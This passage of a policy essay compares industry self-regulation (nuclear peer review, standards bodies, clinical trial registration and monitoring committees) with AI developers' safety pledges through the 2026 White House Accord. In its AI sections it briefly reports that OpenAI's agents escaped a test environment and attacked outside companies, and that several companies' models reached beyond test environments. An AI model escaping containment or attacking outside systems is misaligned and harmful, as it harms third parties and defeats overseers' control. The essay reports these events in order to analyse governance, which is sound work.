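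In *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (2003), Lenox and Nash compared Responsible Care with programmes for chemical distributors, textile makers, and forest and paper companies. Programmes without an explicit threat of expulsion tended to attract the more polluting firms, whereas a credible threat helped to keep them out. This evidence concerns who joins rather than whether members keep the rules, and it comes from only four programmes. The threat of expulsion also works only if membership is valuable, as it is for a Bluetooth member that needs the patent licence.

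#### Inspection by one's peers

American nuclear plant operators had as much reason as chemical companies to fear one another's accidents, but INPO, the inspection body they founded in 1979, has much stronger powers over its members. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the members' chief executives at a yearly meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

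Insurance adds a financial penalty. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its customers to belong to INPO and takes the grades into account when setting premiums. An operator that quit INPO would lose this cover, and a plant with poor grades pays more each year without anyone voting to punish it.

Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, attributes much of INPO's influence to the government regulator behind it. In 1987 the regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, it told the owner's leaders that the company's culture had to change, and the top executives soon left.

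The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Peer review can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which both INPO and the regulator had missed.

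The biggest difference between AI developers and the American electricity companies that founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is competition. Most of those companies had local monopolies at the time, so they lost no customers by showing one another their mistakes. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling but warned that oil companies would worry about revealing trade secrets. AI developers guard their secrets at least as closely. Insurers could still base premiums on safety grades, but the largest developers might prefer to go without insurance.

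### Which AI safety rules could use compatibility?

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, even though a rival had written it, because each new user made it more useful to the others. That December, Anthropic handed it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects. AI developers can evidently agree quickly when compatibility matters to them.

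Some safety rules can be built into such a protocol. MCP includes a procedure for a program to prove that it has permission to use a tool, and the tool's operator can refuse access to programs without this proof. The specification also recommends that a person be able to refuse any action the model proposes. Its developers acknowledge that the protocol cannot enforce this, so a program that never asks its user can still connect.

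Compatibility therefore supports a safety rule when the other party can see a violation and refuse to deal with the violator. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies this to shopping by AI agents. The user signs a digital record of what the agent may buy, and a shop or bank can turn down a purchase that lacks one. It has reason to, because it might otherwise have to refund the money. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, began an initiative on AI agents that covers both security and agents' ability to work together.

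Incident reports benefit less from compatibility. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed a common format with 29 criteria in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). A shared format becomes more useful as more companies adopt it. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, for example, reports in a standard form could have helped other developers search their own records for similar behaviour. But a company can use the format for minor incidents and leave out its worst ones, and a group that shares reports only with contributors would struggle to identify a member that did this.

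Common test suites have a similar weakness. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software lets an evaluator write a test once and run it on many models. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, grades models' answers to dangerous requests on a common scale. Developers gain from using the same tests as their rivals because customers can compare the results. But the software works as well with a model that fails as with one that passes, and a developer can train a model to do well on a known test.

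#### Tying safety to a standard

The body behind an agent protocol could copy Bluetooth SIG and admit only developers whose models had passed a safety evaluation. It would need something to withhold from the developers it excluded, but MCP is open-source software that anyone may use without permission. A new protocol could keep control through a trademark or a register of approved agents that banks and websites consult, but developers might not adopt it when a free one already exists.

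The added rule also has to take less from each member than the standard gives it. In the example with ten firms, each gets 6.5, so a safety rule that takes away 5 would leave 1.5, and no firm would leave alone. But if six of them left together and founded a rival standard without the rule, each would get 2.5. So a safety condition is more secure if the firms that dislike it are too few to form a useful network of their own. Among frontier AI developers, one or two of the largest might be enough to form one.

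Antitrust law also limits such arrangements, because members can use a standard to shut out competitors. The Department of Justice letter describes a case in which makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a vote to keep plastic conduit out of a building code. An AI safety test that only the largest companies could afford would invite the same accusation, so it would be safer for an independent evaluator to run it than for the developers to do so.

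Compatibility gives developers no reason to obey limits on the speed of development. A developer that secretly trains a forbidden model can keep using the shared protocols, so its products will work just as well with everyone else's. The protocol's members could agree to disconnect any developer that broke a pause, but they would first have to catch it, and their own customers might be relying on its models.

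## What do clinical research networks get members to do?

Clinical trials, which test treatments on people, often involve dozens or hundreds of hospitals following one plan. These hospitals compete for patients, grants and authorship, and the drug companies that sponsor many of the trials compete for sales. Neither group gains from compatibility, the benefit that keeps companies in a standards body. Hospitals, researchers and sponsors still accept duties to one another, to journals and to the public. They almost always fulfill some of these duties but neglect others for years, even when the law requires them.

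### Why rivals run trials together

A useful treatment often improves results by only a few percentage points, which is hard to tell from luck in a small group. Suppose 25 percent of patients die with standard care, and a new drug would reduce that to 22 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference, a trial needs about 8,400 patients, half of them on the drug. A hospital that treats 100 such patients a year would need 84 years. If 176 hospitals take part, each has to contribute 48 patients.

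A hospital that leaves a joint trial to run its own gets a study too small to settle the question, so it gains little by leaving. Trial sites are therefore in something close to an assurance game, where each mainly needs to know that enough others will join. The network also gives them benefits it can withhold, such as a payment for each patient, early access to new drugs and a share of the credit.

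Sites are tempted to enrol ineligible patients because their payment and credit depend on how many they enrol. Roger Poisson, a surgeon in Montreal, falsified records for years so that ineligible women could enter breast cancer trials. In 1990 the network's staff noticed two versions of the same operation report with different dates. American investigators found 115 false or invented entries, and the government barred Poisson from federal research money for eight years. The trials' conclusions did not change when statisticians left out his patients. The US National Cancer Institute now requires an audit of every hospital in its trial network at least once every three years. These audits are practical because hospitals keep medical records that an auditor can compare with the data they submitted.

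### How journals made researchers register trials

A sponsor that runs several trials of a drug can publish the favourable ones and withhold the rest. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of hiding trials in which an antidepressant had failed to help children. If researchers enter every trial in a public registry before they enrol the first patient, outsiders can see which trials never produced a paper and which outcome the researchers planned to measure. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* notes that researchers have to declare this outcome before they analyse the data, since otherwise the results can influence which measures they report.

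In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading journals, announced that its members would refuse to publish unregistered trials. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, trials already under way had until September 2005 to register, and the only registry that met the committee's criteria at the time was the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov. The number of trials there rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005. Drug companies had at first resisted, fearing that registration would be burdensome and stifle competition, but Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, calls the eventual response "overwhelming".

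The editors acted together because a journal that refused unregistered trials alone would have lost good papers to its rivals. After that, enforcing the rule was easy. Researchers have good reason to comply, because registration takes little effort and reveals few secrets, while a paper in a leading journal can make a career. When an author is seeking publication, an editor can check for a registration number in a minute, and the journal loses very little by refusing a paper.

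The rule was weaker where these journals had less influence. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a study of a Japanese registry, attributes a peak in registrations around September 2005 mainly to the journals' announcement. Registrations then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years, and rose quickly only from April 2009, when revised national ethics guidelines required registration. Many researchers elsewhere also published without registering. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28 percent of the trials in ten top journals were unregistered, and another that found no registration for 39 percent of published trials. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 64 percent of 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017 had been registered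 in advance.

Editors also tend to check that a trial is registered without comparing the registration with the paper. Ben Goldacre, a British doctor who campaigns for open trial results, led a team that read every trial published in five leading journals over six weeks. In 58 of the 67 trials, the reported outcomes differed enough from the planned ones for the team to write to the journal. The journals printed 23 of the letters.

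### A legal duty that nobody enforced

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can fine sponsors that don't. The government took until 2017 to specify exactly which trials the law covers.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials that were due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 41 percent of them on time and 64 percent in total, counting late reports. Trials run by the US government did worst, with 31 percent reported on time. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but they found no record of any.

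The maximum fine has since risen to $14,724 per trial per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025). A year of fines at that rate would cost $5.4 million. But the FDA considers a fine only if a sponsor has still not acted 30 days after a formal notice, and it sends a preliminary letter before the notice. A sponsor can therefore wait for both warnings and then report without being fined. Few sponsors have received even a warning. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 preliminary letters since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021.

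In 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) asked the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary letters a year and start imposing fines. FDA (2024) refused both requests but agreed to publish the letters. It explained that no software could reliably tell which trials the law covers, so staff have to read confidential files for each one. To impose a fine, the FDA has to prove the breach, and the sponsor can ask for a hearing and then appeal twice, the second time to a federal court. The FDA added that more than 430 inspections had found few breaches and that sponsors had resolved all five formal notices sent by then. The inspections may understate breaches, because inspectors tend to visit companies seeking product approval, which have the most reason to keep their records in order.

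The FDA became more active in 2026. On 30 March it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and said that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, an article by TranspariMED, which campaigns for open trial results, reports that Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania thought the agency should impose fines instead. TranspariMED wrote in May that the agency had never imposed a fine, and the penalties column in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of formal notices was still empty in July. In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

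#### What improved without fines

The share of due trials with no results fell anyway, from 36 percent in DeVito and colleagues' 2019 count to 21.5 percent on an independent tracker that TranspariMED cites. Part of the fall may only reflect the extra years sponsors have had to report old trials. But universities also put more work into reporting. Keyes and colleagues surveyed American academic centres in 2023 and found that 68 percent had a policy on reporting results, up from 35 percent in an earlier survey. The typical centre had half a full-time post for the work, up from less than a tenth. Keyes and colleagues partly credit outside pressure, noting that 40 institutions made large gains after the news site STAT named them.

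Publicity has limits too. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that after UAEM contacted 39 sponsors with poor records, their compliance rose by an average of only 2.17 percent between December 2025 and March 2026, and some sponsors' compliance fell.

Competition for money does not seem to be the main reason trial results go unreported. DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of universities and other non-industry sponsors of reporting on time, after adjusting for other differences. Sponsors with the most registered trials had about twelve times the odds of those with the fewest. A large company has staff whose job is to file the forms, while a university researcher whose treatment failed has little to gain from writing it up. This supports Chayes and Chayes' view that many treaty breaches come from a shortage of staff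 or money. Such shortages do not explain everything, since companies that miss the deadline are less likely than other sponsors to report later, and some companies have hidden results that would have hurt sales.

Even an unenforced law seems to increase reporting a little. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* looked at trials that American law almost never covered, and found that only 1.6 percent had posted results in line with the World Health Organization's recommendations.

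Sponsors do much better when they owe a study to a regulator that has just approved their product. RAPS, a society for people who work in medical regulation, reported in July 2026 that companies had completed the required follow-up studies for nearly nine in ten new drugs and published most of the results. The FDA knows which study it is waiting for, and the company needs the agency's goodwill for its next product.

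### Promises to share data on request

Researchers who publish a trial can let others check their work by sharing the underlying data. Many papers say that the authors will supply it "upon reasonable request". Gabelica and colleagues (2022) tested that promise by requesting the data for 1,792 such papers. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* reports that 93.1 percent of the authors contacted declined or did not reply, and 6.9 percent supplied usable data.

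The medical editors who had succeeded with registration asked for less on data sharing. Since 2018 their journals have required trial papers to state whether the authors will share data, but authors may answer no. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 trials published before this policy with 65 published after it. The investigators obtained data from two trials in each group. Only 11 of the later papers included the statement. Five of those promised data on request, but the investigators could not reach anyone from any of the five.

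Authors promise to share their data to get a paper published, but they have to keep the promise only afterwards, when the journal has nothing left to withhold. Sharing also takes work, and it may help a rival or expose a mistake. Two journals, *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, made sharing itself a condition of publishing a trial. Florian Naudet and colleagues obtained data for 17 of 37 trials in these journals, which is far better but still less than half. A journal could close the gap by asking for the data before it publishes the paper.

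### Lowering the cost of joining

#### One signature instead of many

An American hospital cannot take part in a trial until an ethics board has reviewed the trial. For decades, each hospital in a joint trial usually used its own board, so 50 boards might read the same plan and ask for 50 sets of changes. A hospital may rely on another's board instead, but only under a contract that settles who is responsible for what. If 50 hospitals each wanted the option to rely on any of the others, they would need 1,225 such contracts, one for each pair.

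SMART IRB, a master agreement funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), replaces separately negotiated agreements with one text. A hospital signs it once and can then rely on the review board of any other signatory. More than 1,000 institutions have joined since 2016. The agreement requires little of them. A hospital decides study by study whether to rely on another board, and signing does not commit it to any trial. The text mainly settles questions that lawyers would otherwise negotiate each time, such as who investigates a complaint and who has to tell whom about a problem.

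The NIH also gave hospitals a strong reason to sign. Since January 2018 it has generally required a single ethics review for the multi-site trials it funds, so a hospital that insisted on its own board could lose grants. It is unclear how many would have signed without this rule.

#### RECOVERY

In March 2020, researchers at Oxford University began RECOVERY, a trial of treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19. It enrolled its first patient nine days after the team drafted the plan, and more than 10,000 within about two months. By early June, 176 British hospital organisations, most of those that treat emergencies, were taking part.

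The organisers achieved this by asking very little of overworked staff. A doctor or nurse obtained consent, answered a short online form and learned at once which treatment the computer had picked at random. The hospital filled in one more form when the patient left or died, or after 28 days. National health records supplied most of the rest. Hospitals already stocked the first drugs, and a hospital that lacked one could still help test the others.

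On 16 June, 14 weeks after the first draft of the plan, the team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Among patients on ventilators, 29 percent died with the drug and 41 percent without it. Patients who did not need oxygen got no benefit. Because the forms were short, the trial provided less information about side effects and the best dose, and doctors knew who was getting the drug because there was no placebo. Neither problem matters much for measuring how many patients die.

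### Who may look at the results, and when

Researchers in a trial must stay ignorant of their own results until the end, which is an unusual duty among competitors. If doctors knew that one group was doing slightly better, they might stop enrolling patients or treat the groups differently, and nobody would find out whether the lead was real. But somebody has to watch in case a treatment is killing people, so large trials appoint an independent data monitoring committee, usually a few doctors and a statistician with no stake in the outcome. Only the committee and the statistician who prepares its reports see results by treatment group while the trial is running. The committee advises the organisers to continue, change or stop the trial, usually without telling them the figures.

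#### Why the stopping rule comes first

The committee cannot stop a trial the first time the difference looks convincing, because repeated looks make a false positive more likely. A difference's z-score is its size divided by the amount that chance would typically produce. If a treatment does nothing, the z-score at a single look will pass 1.96 in either direction only 5 percent of the time. But a committee that looks five times, at equal intervals, and stops whenever the score passes 1.96 will wrongly declare an effect 14 percent of the time.

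Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used solution in 1979. The organisers choose the number of looks in advance, and the boundary starts very high and falls with each look. With K equally spaced looks, the boundary at look k is C × √(K/k), where C is a constant that keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. For five looks, C is 2.04.

Suppose a trial plans to enrol 1,000 patients and check the results after every 200. Throughout the trial, 30 percent of patients on standard care die, compared with 20 percent of those on the new drug.

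| Patients so far | Deaths, standard care | Deaths, new drug | z-score | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 20 | 1.63 | 4.56 |
| 400 | 60 | 40 | 2.31 | 3.23 |
| 600 | 90 | 60 | 2.83 | 2.63 |
| 800 | – | – | – | 2.28 |
| 1,000 | – | – | – | 2.04 |

After 400 patients the score is above 1.96, but the committee lets the trial continue because the boundary at that point is 3.23. After 600 the score passes the boundary, and the committee can recommend stopping, so the last 400 patients need not be randomly assigned to one of the two treatments. The extra looks only slightly raise the score needed in a trial that runs to the end, from 1.96 to 2.04.

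The boundary is a guideline, and the committee may also consider side effects or evidence from elsewhere. Because the boundary is fixed beforehand, nobody can move it after seeing which group is doing better.

#### Committees under pressure

RECOVERY's committee had to resist outside pressure in May 2020, when *The Lancet* published a paper linking the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among Covid patients. The World Health Organization suspended the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial. RECOVERY's committee checked the trial's own figures and advised the team to keep enrolling. *The Lancet* retracted the paper within two weeks because nobody could verify its data. In early June, after another request from the British regulator, the committee advised the lead researchers to look at the results themselves. They found that 25.7 percent of the patients on hydroxychloroquine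 had died, compared with 23.5 percent of the others. They concluded that the drug did not help and stopped giving it.

A trial's monitoring committee can also correct its sponsor. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine had been 79 percent effective in an American trial. The committee warned that the company might have used outdated data, and US officials published the warning within a day. AstraZeneca then revised the figure to 76 percent.

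Members of these committees hold information worth a lot of money. In 2008 Sidney Gilman, who chaired the safety committee for an Alzheimer's drug trial, told a hedge fund trader about disappointing results before they became public. The fund made or saved about $275 million. Gilman did this even though he had agreed to keep the results secret and had a distinguished career to lose.

### What could carry over to AI

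AI evaluations have some of the same problems. A developer can run many tests and publish only the flattering ones, or adjust the pass mark once it knows the score. If each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing a safeguard that does not work, a developer that makes useless changes and retests after each one has a 23 percent chance of at least one pass in five attempts. Registering each evaluation in advance, with the model version, the method and the pass mark, would let outsiders see the failed attempts.

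AI developers could evade registration more easily than medical researchers can. A trial needs patients, and each leaves a dated medical record, but a developer can run an evaluation privately in an afternoon and register it only if the result is favorable. The registry would therefore need evidence that the developer cannot produce alone, for example from an outside evaluator that runs the tests or withholds the questions until the developer registers. Somebody would also have to refuse unregistered results, as the journals did, and large customers may be the closest equivalent.

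Several AI companies have published thresholds at which they promise to add safeguards or stop. O'Brien and Fleming's rule suggests that they should also specify how many tests they will run and how the required evidence changes from one test to the next. A trial needs very strong evidence to stop early because stopping is hard to undo. With AI models, release is the step that is hard to undo, especially when a developer publishes the weights, so release should require the strongest evidence.

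The monitoring committee may be the most useful model for an agreement on pacing. It avoids Coe and Vaynman's problem of inspections that reveal too much, because it sees all the results but tells the organisers little more than whether to continue. A similar group could look at several developers' internal results and announce only whether anyone had crossed a limit. It would need better protection against leaks than a medical committee, because Gilman's information was worth far less than the methods behind a leading AI model. It would also depend on developers for its data. In a trial, a separate statistician can hold the results and keep them from the sponsor, but an AI developer always has its own model and can test it at any time.

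A master agreement would be the simplest thing to copy. If five developers each worked with the same eight evaluators, they would need 40 contracts on access, secrecy and the right to publish. With a master agreement, the 13 organizations would each sign once, and each developer could still decide which evaluator to admit for a given model, as with SMART IRB.

### Why trial sites find it easier

Hospitals in a trial are not racing for one prize. If RECOVERY had excluded a hospital, that hospital could not have found the answer first and kept the others from using it, but an AI developer that carries on while its rivals hold back might do something close to that. The duties that work among hospitals, such as filling in a short form or waiting for a committee's advice, require them to give up almost nothing compared with what a limit on speed would require of AI developers.

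Trial networks also have powerful institutions behind them. A drug company accepts a monitoring committee and a fixed stopping rule partly because the FDA may reject a trial without them, and the company cannot sell the drug without the agency's approval. AI developers in most countries need no such approval. RECOVERY had public money, research nurses the health service already employed, and a letter from the UK's chief medical officers urging hospitals to enrol patients in national trials.

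Most research on Covid treatments had less direction. Janet Woodcock and Kevin Bugin of the FDA reviewed 2,895 groups of patients in Covid treatment trials around the world and found that only about 5 percent were in randomised trials large enough to give a clear answer. The researchers running these trials wanted the same thing, and few had much to gain by working alone, but many ran their own small studies because nobody with money or authority had steered them into a shared one.

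## What have AI developers promised each other, and has it held?

AI developers have made most of their safety promises to governments or the public, and very few to each other. If a developer breaks a pledge to the White House, its rivals have no right to inspect it and no agreed way to respond. By contrast, a hospital in a joint trial owes duties to the other hospitals and to the sponsor, who can audit it.

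| Pledge | Who made it | What it covers | Where a breach would show | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Testing, security, public reports | Published reports, or their absence | Bad publicity, perhaps a deception case |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | A published safety policy with risk thresholds | A missing policy; a crossed threshold shows only inside the company | Bad publicity |
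| Companies' own safety policies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others | Safeguards before release | Mostly inside the company | Rivals may relax their own safeguards |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls and audits | Reports to the company's own board | Nothing specified |
| Shared capability limits, November 2026 | Nobody yet | How capable a model may become | Test scores that developers publish | Not settled |

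### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test models before release, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best available at the time.

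Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had made public. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero. Neither outsiders nor the other parties to an agreement could tell it apart from a careless one. High scores are hard to interpret too, because OpenAI was already publishing long reports on its models before it signed.

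That month OpenAI also pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but nobody outside the company could check whether it kept the promise. The team broke up in May 2024 after its leaders resigned, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, each promised to publish a safety policy by February 2025 that set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By the end of 2025, METR had counted 12 published policies. Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline only with a draft, then missed its own date for the final version by about three months.

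Companies also disagreed with their critics about what they had promised. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later, saying the release was experimental. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. These disputes fit Chayes and Chayes' view that unclear terms cause many breaches, although each company chose the reading that suited it.

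Developers have kept some burdensome promises. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI did the same for its ChatGPT agent two months later. Because both companies still released their products, these cases don't show what a developer would do if its policy required it to withhold a valuable model while a rival sold one.

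### Clauses about competitors

Several developers have described how a rival's conduct could release them from their promises. In the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment, and still keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

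Anthropic's policy had a similar footnote. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then add little to the total risk. It would also press the American government to regulate. Google DeepMind set out no such procedure, but noted in its policy that its protections would be much less effective if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

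In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

A competitor clause lets a developer respond to a rival's advance without breaking its commitments. In the first section's payoff table, responding raises the developer's payoff from 0.6 to 1.0, so the clause reduces the fear of being left behind. If the rival expects this response, the clause can also deter it from cheating, much as the threat of a race does.

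The clauses have an advantage over promises about training because they respond to a release, which everyone can see. But each developer decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. Developers also haven't agreed how long a response should last, whereas the members of the cartel in Green and Porter's model have. OpenAI's clause has no date or condition for restoring the old safeguards, so one careless release could lower standards permanently.

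A careless release also becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. If a developer has five rivals, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 23 percent. With ten rivals, it is 40 percent.

### From an open letter to an accord

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 could not bind their employers. They could only refuse to work, resign or speak publicly, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned about the technology. Within days, the heads of the companies also called for a slowdown.

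On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was starting to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that by 2026 an extra year or two of work on those dangers could greatly reduce the risk.

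The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to evaluators inside the company without waiting for anyone else. Speed limits would have to wait for the others.

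*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk's support was a surprise because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Hassabis praised the direction but said the details needed work, and none of the three said how fast AI development should go.

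Amodei also argued that companies in democracies would fall behind Chinese developers if they slowed down by more than their lead, and Berkowitz notes that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. ABC News describes several possible agreements with China. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Common tests before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. He thought that going from extremely fast to only somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage.

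#### What the companies signed

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems;
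- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives all the reports.

The accord's wording about hacking (quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026) followed incidents at several companies. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond a test environment (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies that signed also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but left open whether the measures should later become law.

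The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it and that someone would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the Accord gives them no means of doing so. Each company hires its own auditor, the auditor reports to that company's board, and nobody has to publish the results or show them to a rival.

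Seventeen days after the endorsements, the companies had signed the Accord, which contains nothing about speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement, while Amodei called it only "a start". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves questions open. The Accord looks like the shallow agreements that Downs and colleagues describe, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, though it may have required more of the other companies.

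### Can audits help without a speed limit?

Even if the Accord does not slow the race, as Gan argues, audits could reduce danger by leading companies to do more safety research. Gan estimates this effect by raising the share of compute that all three developers in the racing model devote to safety.

| Compute for safety | Compute the racers then spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe if they race | Chance under a common rule |
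|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

A fivefold increase in safety research lowers the risk by about 21 percentage points, while a common rule without any increase lowers it by 69. Developers respond to safer technology by going faster, which cancels part of the benefit. Audits might instead make the same amount of safety research more productive. If it became 25 percent more productive and nobody sped up, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But developers would then raise their research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, and the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

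The model probably exaggerates this reaction. In the table's last row, safety and capability research use all the compute and leave none for customers. Gan's developers accept that because their payoff depends only on what they own at the end of the race, whereas real companies need revenue along the way. On the other hand, the Accord does not require any increase in safety research, so its effect could also be smaller than in the table.

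Audits could make a later speed limit possible, which is the better reply to Gan. Amodei calls placing evaluators inside companies the key step in verifying any promise about pacing, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Fudenberg and Koh's results on hidden capabilities support this.

The Accord's auditors would need a broader job for that. They check whether a company's controls work, but a company can have excellent controls while developing as fast as it can. Someone would have to ask them to also measure speed and tell the other companies whether each was within the limit. The regular meetings would be an obvious place to agree on this.

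In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for laws on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. A law could bind companies that would not sign anything and impose penalties that the Accord lacks. But turning the Accord's four layers into law would still let companies choose their own speed.

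Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. This gives rivals little reason to plan around a pause. It is still consistent with Anthropic's earlier conditional statement about pausing, provided Amodei thinks the condition will never be met.

Amodei thinks some progress can happen without agreements. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. That may explain how evaluators spread from Anthropic to OpenAI. Companies competing for staff can benefit from visible practices that barely reduce their lead, but a company that slowed down would give up its lead.

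### Limits measured by perplexity

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes perplexity as a shared metric for industry-wide limits.

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, and later teach it to answer questions or write code. Suppose the model gave the words that actually came next at three points in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this cube root, 4. A model that guessed each time among four equally likely words would also have a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity,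 called loss, which here is 1.39.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would set a series of common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November, which applies the same idea to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

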